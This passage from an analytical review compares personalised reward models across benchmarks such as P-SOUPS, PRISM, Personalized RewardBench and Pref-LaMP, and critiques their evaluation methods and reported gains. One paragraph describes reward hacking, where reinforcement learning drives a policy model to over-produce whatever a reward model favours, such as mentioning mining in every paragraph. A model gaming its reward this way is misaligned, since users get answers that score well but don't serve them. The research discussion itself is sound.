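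| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model | 85.2% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model | 74.7% | 72.2% | 67.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model | 54.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% |

The 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline for the easy pairs. Tao and colleagues had another reward model rate how wordy each answer was, and on the easy pairs the evaluators had chosen the wordier answer 84% of the time. A model could therefore beat Skywork's 74.7% by ignoring the persona and always choosing the wordier answer. The same rule is right on 61% of the hard pairs, so a score near 70% there is better evidence that a model used the persona.

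In a separate comparison, models did better with the persona than without it. Giving them pieces of the persona's history retrieved for the question instead helped little or not at all. This agrees with Bespoke, where a chatbot gained more from a profile written for the query than from the raw sessions.

The evaluators' labels may still be wrong about real people who fit the description. In one example, a user from Northeast China asks what to eat to recover faster after skiing. Tao and colleagues fault the retrieved history for mentioning a fat-loss diet but leaving out where the user comes from, because they think the advice should suit the cold and the regional food. A real skier from that region might care more about the diet. The researchers also removed pairs with too little agreement among the evaluators, so the benchmark favours cases where nine people agree on what a persona would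 like.

### Eight models on three datasets

Dong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of designs, testing eight reward models on two datasets with simulated users and one with real annotators. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, amount of information and style. PersonalLLM has eight more, each based on a different reward model. TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had labelled the most pairs.

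| | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which at least one user disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| **Accuracy with the largest training set** | | | |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
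| User's similar past choices added to the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| One model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM (shared model, one learned vector per user) | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The paper's claim of "up to 6%" refers to the last two rows. Personalized RM beat one model per user by 6 percentage points on P-SOUPS and TL;DR, and by 2 on PersonalLLM. It beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS and 14 on PersonalLLM, which both use simulated data, but by only 4 on TL;DR. All of these users were in the training data.

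The largest training sets also had far more labels than most people would ever supply: 50,000 for P-SOUPS, 100,000 for PersonalLLM and 35,000 for TL;DR. These appear to be counts per user, since TL;DR's 179,000 labels from five people come to about 36,000 each. With 1,000 labels, Personalized RM matched one model per user on PersonalLLM, at 74%, but scored 55% on P-SOUPS, where one model per user scored 74%. On TL;DR, every model trained on 1,000 labels did worse than the existing reward model. Personalized RM needed a lot of data to learn what the users had in common before sharing could help. With reward factorisation, sharing helped most when labels were scarce, as one would expect.

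Adding past choices to the prompt did no better than guessing on any dataset, probably because the language model was Llama 2 7B, which had no training for the task. SynthesizeMe also puts past choices in the prompt, and its results with newer models are better.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for people with unusual tastes. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences correctly 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Personalized RM was correct 57% of the time, and a model trained only on this user's labels was correct 71% of the time. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for each of the eight users. Unless the table contains a copying error, VPL had probably learned not to use its user vectors.

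Personalized RM has no built-in way to handle a new user, so Dong and colleagues tested other methods on new simulated users from PersonalLLM. GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 labels per user and 85% with 100. A separate model trained on all of a user's labels also reached 85%, and the pooled model reached 74%. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's 30 labels reduced its accuracy to 71%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73%.

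### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also checked whether personalised training made a reward model worse at judgements that shouldn't depend on taste. They trained an existing reward model further on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is meant to be better for everyone.

| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
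| None | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, one model per user | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, one model per user | 93% | 84% |

On all three datasets, the pooled model lost more accuracy on safety than the personalised models did. The losses therefore seem to come from further training on these labels rather than from training on one person at a time, although the researchers call them a "personalization tax" and warn of declines of up to 20%. Conflicting labels may reduce accuracy further, because they push a pooled model in opposite directions without adding information about the pair.

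The loss is still a practical problem for a developer whose reward model is already accurate on safety. Training it on one P-SOUPS user's labels lowers its safety accuracy by 10 points on average, compared with 22 for pooled training. A developer could use the original model to screen out unsafe answers and the personalised one only to choose among the rest, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

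### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

The five TL;DR annotators judged summaries of other people's posts. Two larger datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, record what people thought of answers in their own chatbot conversations. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like. PRISM recruited people from many countries, encouraged them to discuss values and controversial topics, and had them rate several answers at each turn on a scale from 1 to 100.

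Ryan and colleagues grouped these labels by person into a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench. They kept people with at least five labelled pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to select questions on which tastes might differ. They then kept the pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed most. This left 131 Arena users with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM users with a median of 22. They reserved half of the users for testing, in which a method gets some of each user's labels and predicts the rest.

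The paper that introduces SynthesizeMe, a persona-writing method, reports a 4.4% improvement on Arena in its abstract. This is a gain of 4.4 percentage points for Llama 70B, from 57.6% with a prompt that imitates ChatGPT's memory to 62.0% with SynthesizeMe. Neither method involved training the judge. A pooled reward model with ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored 71.5%.

When Ryan and colleagues added SynthesizeMe's prompts to this kind of trained reward model, accuracy hardly changed. With Llama 8B, it rose from 68.3% to 69.7% on Arena and fell from 64.3% to 62.7% on PRISM. The margins of error are about 5 points on Arena and 2 on PRISM, so the prompts may have helped slightly, hurt slightly or had no effect. The training data excluded only the pairs used for testing, so it could include other labels from the test users.

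GPO, VPL and PAL all scored well below the pooled model, at 54% to 61% on Arena and 54% to 58% on PRISM. The comparison somewhat favours the pooled model because it was trained on the unfiltered data, which includes thousands of labels from people with too few pairs to personalise for. Developers could also train on unfiltered data in practice, though, and these results suggest that many labels from other people can improve accuracy more than a few from the person whose preferences are being predicted.

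P-GenRM, which writes an analysis and a rubric for each question, has the best published results on this benchmark among the methods considered here. Zhang and colleagues gave it three of each person's past choices.

| Reward model (Llama 8B) | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled training plus SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one analysis | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, sixteen analyses and eight similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

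With one analysis, P-GenRM beats the pooled model by about 5 percentage points on Arena and 2 on PRISM. The lead grows to about 9 and 5 points with the extra analyses and similar users. However, P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it scores, and it learned from analyses by OpenAI's o3. Both could improve its judgement of answers for any user. A P-GenRM trained in the same way without the past choices would show how much those choices contribute, but the paper's main comparison doesn't include one.

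When P-GenRM used the histories of eight similar people instead of its analyses of the person's own history, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. The model therefore used the history it was given, and was much more accurate with the right person's history than with those of similar people. But 57.7% is also below the pooled model's 63.3%, so part of the drop may come from the wrong histories reducing accuracy, and the drop doesn't measure how much the right history helps.

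Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the prompt. They asked an untrained Llama 8B to reason about which answer was better, then added the person's past choices. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.5% on Arena, which is within the margin of error, and from 52.6% to 56.2% on PRISM. In a test on a sample of PRISM, o3 scored 62.4% with no information about the person, 64.0% when it first inferred a persona, and 66.2% when it also had the person's own statements about the style and qualities they wanted. Ryan and colleagues found past choices more useful than demographic details such as age and occupation. With Llama 70B on PRISM, SynthesizeMe scored 57.8% and a prompt with demographics scored 53.9%.

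PLUS trains a summariser and a reward model together, and its abstract reports the largest gain, with accuracy 11–77% better than a Bradley-Terry model's. These figures must be relative, because a gain of 77 percentage points would need a baseline of 23% or less, far below guessing. A 77% relative gain is possible only if the baseline is below about 56%, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Pooled models score that low when nearly every pair is disputed, as in P-SOUPS, but trained pooled models score between 62% and 71% on Arena and PRISM. An 11% relative gain from a baseline of 64% would be 7 percentage points.

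### Testing only on disputed pairs

A personalised reward model can score higher than a pooled one without learning anything about individual people, if it is better at predicting preferences in general. A test on disputed pairs rules out this explanation. If every pair in the test has opposite labels in equal numbers, like Ruth's and Karl's on the electric-car pair, any pooled model scores exactly 50%, so a score reliably above 50% must come from information about the person.

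The equal numbers matter because if three people preferred A and one preferred B, a model that always picked A would be 75% accurate without using any information about them.

*TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to video. Nine annotators, five of them professional video creators, compared videos that different AI systems had made from the same request. TasteRoute learns a vector for each annotator and predicts which system's video that person will prefer. Its accuracy on disputed pairs was 55.2%, which is modest given that it had learned from the same people's earlier labels. But its task is harder than a reward model's, because it chooses a system before any video exists and so can't compare the two videos.

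The same annotators disagreed more often when neither video had a reported defect. In those cases, two annotators agreed on the better video 57% of the time for videos made from text and 62% for videos made from an image, compared with about 84% when one of them had rejected either video as unacceptable. If people judge text the same way, better chatbots will produce more disputed pairs, because fewer comparisons will include an answer that everybody rejects.

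Choi and colleagues ran a version of the test on text, with simulated users. They split the two-group pairs by whether the groups agreed. The pooled model scored 74.5% on the agreed pairs and 49.9% on the disputed ones. VPL scored 72.7% and 50.3%, so its advantage over chance came almost entirely from preferences that both groups shared. CoPL did about as well on disputed pairs as the separate models that were given the group labels. The pooled model was the best of the trained models on agreed pairs, so CoPL's overall score implies that it got at least 54% of the disputed pairs right.

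P-SOUPS is close to a disputed-pair test, because its users disagree on every pair and majority opinion predicts each user's choices only 51% to 59% of the time. Personalized RM's 86% is therefore strong evidence that it learned the individual simulated users' preferences. The RPR (reasonable preference reversal) text data is also close to a disputed-pair test, because each pair of answers comes with two written contexts that reverse which answer is better. A model that ignores the context can't do better than 50%. But the context states what matters for the answer, whereas a model that serves Ruth usually has to infer it.

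PRISM and Arena can't easily provide such a test for real people, because few of them judged the same pairs. Ryan and colleagues' filter doesn't solve this, because five language models can disagree about a pair just because its two answers are close in quality. TL;DR is more promising, since several annotators labelled the same summaries and disagreed on about half of the pairs. But Dong and colleagues report accuracy on all the TL;DR pairs together, so it isn't clear whether Personalized RM's 4-point lead came from the disputed ones.

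The disputed-pair score also gives an idea of how much overall accuracy can rise. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref were disputed. If a personalised reward model got 55.2% of such pairs right and matched the best pooled model on the rest, its overall accuracy would rise by about 2 percentage points (0.39 × 5.2).

### Why gains are larger for simulated people

The table shows by how many percentage points each method beat a pooled reward model. The SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM figures are for Llama 8B, and the P-GenRM figures use one analysis.

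| Method and data | Labels from | Labels per user | User seen in training? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RM, P-SOUPS | Simulated users | 50,000 | Yes | 37 |
| Personalized RM, PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 100,000 | Yes | 14 |
| GPO, PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 30 | No | 9 |
| CoPL, four groups | Simulated users | 16 | No | 6 |
| CoPL, two groups | Simulated users | 8 | No | 1 |
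| Personalized RM, TL;DR | Real people | 35,000 | Yes | 4 |
| P-GenRM, Arena | Real people | 3 | No | 5 |
| P-GenRM, PRISM | Real people | 3 | No | 2 |
| SynthesizeMe, Arena | Real people | Often 5 to 15 | Possibly some labels | 1 |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | Real people | Often 5 to 15 | Possibly some labels | −2 |

The gain is largest on P-SOUPS because its users disagree so much that a pooled model can do little better than guess, so personalisation can add up to about 45 points. On TL;DR, the majority opinion matches each annotator's labels 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation can improve on a perfect pooled model by at most about 13 to 19 points, before allowing for labelling mistakes.

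But disagreement doesn't explain why Personalized RM gained 14 points on PersonalLLM and only 4 on TL;DR, since TL;DR has more pairs on which a large minority opposes the majority. Label noise must be part of the reason. Simulated users never contradict themselves, while Dong and colleagues think that people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. But if only the test labels were noisy, about 36% of them would have to be randomly flipped to shrink a 14-point gain to 4. Noise in the training labels reduces the gain further, because the reward model learns some of the mistakes as preferences.

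Simulated preferences are probably also easier to learn. A PersonalLLM user is a reward model, so another reward model trained on its choices only has to reproduce what a similar network can already compute. The P-SOUPS answers were written by models instructed to satisfy opposite preferences, so the text contains clear signs of those preferences. But a real annotator may prefer a summary because of something she knows about the subject, which can't be inferred from the two summaries.

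A shortage of labels can't explain the small gain on TL;DR, where each annotator supplied about 35,000, but it may well matter on Arena. Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe's accuracy with an untrained judge rose by about 0.8 points for every extra label between 2 and 15 labels per person. GPO needed only 30 labels to predict new PersonalLLM users well, but those simulated users differ only in how they weight a few reward models. GPO scored about 56% on PRISM, which has real people and usually fewer labels.

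CoPL's results suggest that using simulated users doesn't by itself guarantee a large gain. CoPL beat the pooled model by 1 to 6 points with 8 or 16 labels per user and answers that a small model could not easily distinguish. P-GenRM's gain with real people was about the same. The 14- and 37-point gains came from users with tens of thousands of labels each, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would gain with a dozen labels from each customer.

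## A benchmark of answers that differ in how well they fit one person

When someone on Chatbot Arena or PRISM prefers one answer to another, the label doesn't show whether the answer suited that person or was better in general. Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark released in April 2026, is designed to separate the two. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one answer that covers what a real person wanted to know and another that should be about as good in general but leaves those things out. A reward model has to pick the first answer.

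### What the askers wanted

The questions come from an earlier benchmark, *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), which uses posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each post's title, usually about a dozen words, became the question. The body, where the asker explained the problem in more detail, was hidden from the models that wrote answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro turned this hidden text into a rubric of about five subjects that the asker wanted an answer to cover. The asker's earlier posts, more than 100 on average, served as the user history.

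Gemini also removed factual questions that have the same answer for everyone, and posts with too little detail for a rubric. Annotators compared 100 of the rubrics with the original posts and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 5. The remaining questions fall into three categories: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

The askers wrote these needs down themselves, but the rubrics are incomplete. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that askers may forget to mention something or not know what they want. The rubrics also list subjects, so they mostly concern what an answer covers. Ruth's interest in mining could appear in one, but her dislike of bullet points probably wouldn't.

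Salemi and Zamani tested whether the past posts help by having three models answer the questions with different information about the asker. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every subject in the rubric. The table shows the average scores, rescaled from 0 to 1.

| What the model received besides the question | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
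|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.468 |
| Posts by a random user | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.374 |
| The asker's own posts | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| The asker's own posts and a predicted rubric | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.534 |

Answers scored much higher when the model saw the asker's own posts than when it saw a stranger's, but GPT-4o-mini's answers scored barely higher than with no posts. Most of its gain came from the predicted rubric, a list of subjects the asker would probably want covered. A separate model, called a planner, wrote this list after reading the question and up to ten relevant past posts. Salemi and Zamani had trained the planner on about 24,000 other questions with known rubrics, so it could have learned what StackExchange users want in general. But scores rose as it received more of the asker's posts, so the history also contributed.

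Both of the paper's headline gains rely on the planner. Gemma achieved the first, an improvement of up to 39% over no personalisation. The second, an improvement of up to 62% over using a stranger's history, compares Gemma with the planner and the person's own posts to Gemma with no planner and a stranger's posts. Without the planner on either side, this second gain is 42%.

*Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) still scores answers this way, but uses GPT-6-luna to write the rubrics and Claude Haiku 5.5 to rate the answers.

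### How the pairs were made

Personalized RewardBench uses the 2,830 questions in LaMP-QA's test set. A language model wrote two answers to each question, each at most 100 words long. For the preferred answer, the model received the question, the asker's past posts and the rubric, with instructions to cover what the asker expected. For the rejected answer, it received the same rubric, but the prompt described it as a list of things the asker did not expect to see and told the model to avoid them.

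Both prompts also told the model to match the asker's style and draw on the asker's interests. The rejected answers are therefore personalised too, and may mention the right hobby or degree course. This design is sensible because a reward model can't score well just by favouring any answer that mentions the user.

In one pair, a doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, a comparison of research methods and the effect on productivity. The preferred answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer refers to the student's work in ethnomusicology and interest in computing, and suggests moving the project towards newer subjects, but doesn't mention talking to the supervisor.

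The label is surely right, but someone who had never seen the student's past posts could have given the same label, because the rejected answer doesn't answer the question. The developers chose this pair because it comes first in its category, not to make the benchmark look good or bad.

### Accuracy with and without the person's history

Without any past posts, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 75.94%. When the developers gave it both the past posts and the true rubric, it scored 97.8% on arts, 98.6% on society and 99.1% on lifestyle. They conclude that the labels are consistent and that existing reward models fall short because they can't infer what each person wants.

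The gap of more than 20 percentage points probably overstates what a reward model could gain from a person's history, because some of what an asker wants appears only in the hidden text. Suppose Ruth asks how electric-car batteries are recycled because she has to give a talk to schoolchildren next week. A reward model could not infer from last year's posts that it should favour an answer with examples for children. A fairer upper limit would be how well people can predict the rubric after reading the past posts.

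Larger models did not reliably score higher. InternLM2's reward model with 7 billion parameters scored between 66% and 75% on the three categories, while the version with 20 billion scored between 64% and 68%. The margin of error is about 3 points in each category.

Adding the past posts to the reward model's prompt lowered accuracy. The developers attribute this to a mismatch with training, since ordinary reward models learn from prompts and answers without a user's old posts. Results in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) fit this explanation. When two ordinary reward models received the competing answer as extra input on Personalized RewardBench, one fell from 64.7% to 60.6% and the other from 68.6% to 61.9%. Unfamiliar text can therefore lower accuracy even when it isn't a user history, although the same change improved some scores on other benchmarks.

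The developers then trained a planner on the LaMP-QA training data to predict a rubric from the question and past posts. Giving the reward model this rubric in place of the posts restored its accuracy and often raised it above the level without any history. A similar step had helped in Bespoke and LaMP-QA.

But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from information about the person. The developers compared the planner against using no history and against using the raw posts, but not against a planner that saw only the question. Such a planner might predict that anyone asking about a supervisor wants advice on the conversation, and that prediction would be enough for the example above.

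### Models trained to use a history

The developers also trained five kinds of reward model, each with and without a description of the user. The table gives the average accuracy over the three categories.

| Method | Llama 3B, without | Llama 3B, with | Llama 8B, without | Llama 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
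| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The description raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and category with the 8B model, but in only 5 with the 3B model. PAL changed the most, gaining over 5 points with the 8B model and losing nearly 6 with the 3B model. Ordinary training on the 3B model, without the description, had the best average in the table.

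These results are weak evidence against the personalised methods. The developers trained them on Chatbot Arena votes and tested them on StackExchange questions, so the low scores partly reflect how poorly the training carried over. Arena has no user histories like those in LaMP-QA, so the developers had Qwen3.5-9B summarise each Arena user's past questions into a short persona. A model trained on those personas may not be able to use someone's old posts about a doctorate. The ordinary 3B model was also trained on Arena and tested on StackExchange, and it still reached 70%, so general preferences seem to carry over better than personal ones.

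VPL and PAL also had to work without the preference labels they were designed to use, because LaMP-QA has none from the askers. VPL instead received a written description of each asker, and for PAL a small network predicted each asker's weights from their five most recent posts. A developer can therefore learn little from the two methods' low scores about how they would do with a few labelled pairs from each user.

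The paper is also unclear about what "without" means for ordinary training. It describes these models in one place as having no user profile, but elsewhere says they received "profile-style user context" and lacked only the persona summary. If the second description is right, the table shows the effect of adding a summary to a history the model already had, and that effect would naturally be small.

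### Do the pairs differ only in personal fit?

The developers claim that the answers in each pair differ only in personal preference and that both are of high general quality. The ratings they collected don't fully support this. In one category, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A score of 4.30 still suggests a decent answer, but a reward model that always favoured the more helpful one could get many pairs right without any information about the asker. Some difference was almost inevitable, because the model writing the rejected answer had to avoid the subjects that mattered most.

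The developers partly accept this point. They explain that a person's rubric often overlaps with standards most people share, such as clear structure and practical advice, which is why reward models score well above 50% without any history. They argue that the overlap is limited, since accuracy levels off at 70% to 75%. But that range only reflects the models they tested, and a model that judges general quality better might score higher.

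The two answers in each pair also differ unusually widely in how well they meet the rubric. People who rated them against the rubric agreed with the label in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs and rated both answers equally in the other three. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.97 for the preferred answers and 0.12 for the rejected ones. Qwen 2.5 32B, judging with the same rubrics, agreed with people on 97.5% of pairs. The developers use this figure to defend their automatic judge, and it does show that the labels follow the rubrics.

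In LaMP-QA, the same Qwen model agreed with people much less often. Salemi and Zamani took 100 questions and compared answers that a model had written with and without the planner's help. Qwen gave the higher score to the answer the annotators preferred 73% of the time. When Qwen compared the two answers directly, swapping their order changed its choice in 78% of cases. The difference between 97.5% and 73% suggests that choosing between ordinary answers is much harder than choosing between these artificial ones.

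Ordinary personalised answers were also hard to judge in the study by Zhang, Liu and August. Even the stronger language models, such as GPT-5.4, matched human ratings about as poorly as the trained reward models did. None of the human raters in these studies had asked the questions themselves. Both research teams regard the person the answer is for as the best judge, but Salemi and Zamani consider it impractical to return to the same people for every new study.

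### Style and the model that wrote the answers

A reward model could also score well by recognising the style of the preferred answers. The developers tested this with two simple classifiers that were given no information about an answer's subject matter. One used the frequencies of 150 common words such as "the" and "with", and the other used features such as length and punctuation. The classifiers identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. The developers consider this too low for style to explain the results, especially since the classifiers had been trained on other pairs from the benchmark.

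Still, the common-word classifier's 65.0% on arts questions is well above chance, and the best of six ordinary reward models scored 66.7%. If the classifiers labelled each answer separately, they would probably have been more accurate comparing the two answers in a pair. If style scores are normally distributed and independent, 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs.

For better evidence, the developers had Qwen 2.5 32B paraphrase every answer with different vocabulary and sentence structure. The accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so they were probably not relying on particular phrases. However, the accuracies on the original answers in this test don't match those elsewhere in the paper. For example, Skywork's 8B model averages 62.0% here and 68.6% in the main results. Paraphrasing also leaves content unchanged, including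 the failure of some answers to address the question about the supervisor.

The developers say Gemini 3 Flash wrote the pairs. It also scored best without the rubric and served as the judge that saw the rubric. Preferring its own writing wouldn't help Gemini, because it wrote both answers in each pair, but it might recognise how it responds when told to cover or avoid something. An appendix says the developers used Qwen 2.5 32B for "benchmark generation", so it is less certain which model wrote what. The high accuracy with the rubric doesn't depend on which model wrote the pairs, since both models that saw it got at least 97% right, but Gemini's lead without the rubric is more doubtful.

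### Newer scores and the missing second person

Published Personalized RewardBench scores are hard to find for the successors to the general chat models in the original tests. The most recent results are for DynamicRubric, a method from *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*. Its scores don't beat 75.94%, but they show how much accuracy can rise without personalisation.

In DynamicRubric, a language model reads the question and the competing answers, writes yes-or-no criteria based on how the answers differ, and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. A second model checks every answer against the criteria, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it passes. Neither model receives a user history. With Qwen3-8B writing the criteria, DynamicRubric scored 53.7% on Personalized RewardBench before Qwen3-8B was trained and 73.3% after it was trained on general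 preference data.

Much of this increase probably came from breaking ties. The researchers report strict accuracy, which apparently counts a tie as an error, since the untrained model scored only 36.4% on another set of pairs, where random guessing would score about 50%. They also trained a version that was rewarded only for criteria that some answers passed and others failed, regardless of which ones passed. This training gave it no information about which answers people prefer, but it still scored 72.4%. So a model that can detect how two answers differ can often pick the correct one without any information about who asked.

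This is possible because every question in Personalized RewardBench has only one asker. No pair has opposite labels for two people, so a pooled reward model could in principle get all 2,830 right, compared with at most 50% of the disputed pairs from the previous section. To make disputed pairs, the developers would need two askers with different rubrics for the same question, like the two Bespoke participants who asked about social media. Each person's preferred answer would then be the other's rejected one.

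With existing data, a developer can run a weaker check by replacing the asker's past posts with a stranger's, as Salemi and Zamani did when generating answers. If the reward model's accuracy doesn't fall, it was not using anything specific to the asker. If accuracy falls, the developer would also need to measure it without any history, because a stranger's history can lower accuracy by itself, as it may have done with P-GenRM.

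## Whether a more accurate reward model gives people better answers

A reward model helps Ruth only if it leads a chatbot to give her better new answers, and a model with high pairwise accuracy on existing answers can fail to do that.

### Why better ranking may not help

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the policy model has sampled. Suppose 2% of a policy model's answers about electric cars would suit Ruth. Then about 72% of batches of 16 will contain no suitable answer, so even a perfect reward model couldn't select one.

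If a batch does contain a good answer, the reward model must rank it above all the others. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one sampled answer in 20 is a poor one that it scores above everything else. It will be about 90% accurate on random pairs. But 56% of batches of 16, and 96% of batches of 64, will contain at least one of these poor answers, and best-of-N will return one. A larger N makes a batch more likely to contain a good answer, but also gives the reward model more chances to make a bad mistake.

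Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it trains the policy model to produce more of whatever scores well. If a reward model has learned from Ruth's labels to favour answers that mention mining, the policy model may start to mention mining in every paragraph. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal it if none of the labelled pairs contained an answer that mentioned mining so often.

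### Titles that researchers wrote themselves

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared how well reward models ranked answers with the quality of the text they helped to produce. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model steers the policy model while it writes. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the software takes the most likely next tokens and gives each one a combined score:

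$$\text{score} = \ln(\text{probability}) + w \times \text{reward}$$

The software then adds the token with the highest score to the answer. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.2, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1. If the weight w is 1, the scores are −0.49 and −0.20, so the software picks the second token. If w is 0.1, the scores are −0.67 and −1.10, so it picks the first, as the policy model would have done alone.

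The researchers added up this combined score over each whole answer and measured how often it ranked labelled pairs correctly, which they call policy accuracy. On the TL;DR summaries, LoRe, which gives each person weights on shared reward functions, was 83% accurate as a reward model and 81% accurate when combined with the policy model. Reward factorisation fell from 65% to between 47% and 50%. The policy model alone scored 62% to 65%, so adding reward factorisation made it worse at recognising the preferred summary.

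Across all the methods on TL;DR, Kendall's correlation between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy model. So if you chose between two methods by picking the one with the more accurate reward model, it would also have the higher policy accuracy only about 54% to 65% of the time.

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing answers, so Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark, Pref-LaMP, to test new ones. For each abstract of a researcher's paper, the preferred title is the one the researcher wrote, and the rejected title comes from a similar paper. The policy model also writes a title for each abstract, and software compares it with the researcher's. The benchmark covers 126 researchers with about 49 labelled pairs each, and the methods can use some of each researcher's pairs to learn their preferences.

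The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts the words that two texts share and adjusts for their lengths. Suppose Ruth titled an article "The hidden cost of battery mining" and a model suggests "The environmental cost of battery production". Four of the six words match, so the score is 67 out of 100. "Battery mining: the hidden cost" scores 91. A related measure, ROUGE-L, counts only shared words that appear in the same order, and gives this title 55. "What electric cars leave underground" scores zero on both, though Ruth might like it just as well.

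These are the results with a policy model of 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85% | 69% | 46.0 |
| Pooled, with the score averaged over tokens | 85% | 78% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 66% | 71% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85% | 67% | 41.1 |
| Reward factorisation | 51% | 70% | 45.8 |
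| VPL | 44% | 68% | 37.6 |
| Random examples of the person's choices in the prompt | – | 75% | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples of the person's choices in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

LoRe's reward model was 19 percentage points less accurate than the pooled one, yet the titles generated with each scored the same. Averaging the pooled model's score over tokens gave the highest policy accuracy but much worse titles. Neither reward model accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1 at any size of policy model, and the correlations were all slightly negative.

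The best method used no reward model. It put the eight of the person's past choices most relevant to the new abstract in the prompt. This beat LoRe, the best personalised reward model, by 2.9 points. If titles are about ten words long, that is roughly three more matching words in every ten titles. The advantage depended on the size of the policy model. With 3 billion parameters, the method was ahead by 1.7 points, but with 0.5 or 1.5 billion it was about 1.5 points behind.

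Rezk and colleagues recommend using retrieved examples instead of personalised reward models for policy models with at least 3 billion parameters. We think this is sensible advice for tasks like writing titles, but the evidence is narrower than the recommendation. They tested only reward-guided decoding, leaving out best-of-N as too slow and per-user reinforcement learning as too expensive. In reward-guided decoding, the reward model scores unfinished text, and a model that does this badly might still choose well between finished answers.

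Pref-LaMP also measures personal preference only weakly. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often rule it out because it doesn't match the abstract. This probably explains how a pooled model reached 85%. The retrieved examples could have helped by showing what academic titles look like or supplying terms from the author's field, rather than by revealing the author's taste. Using a stranger's titles as examples would help separate these explanations.

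Some of the reward models may hardly have affected the text. At all four sizes of policy model, the pooled model and LoRe had ROUGE-1 scores within 0.03 points of each other, possibly because the researchers' tuning gave both rewards too little weight to change many tokens. The low averages for VPL and the alternating version of LoRe are unreliable because their scores had standard deviations of 14 and 8 points across training runs.

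The experiment shows the risk of using a reward model to evaluate text it helped produce. The pooled model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 scores were only half a point higher. GenARM, a pooled model designed to score text token by token, scored its guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was slightly lower than that of the unguided titles.

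### Six reward models are too few

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about their own benchmark, calling accuracy on it a "faithful predictor" of how well a reward model will steer a policy model. They tested this with six reward models and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small policy model. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers in one test and was used to train the policy model by reinforcement learning in the other. Qwen 2.5 32B then scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the asker's true rubric.

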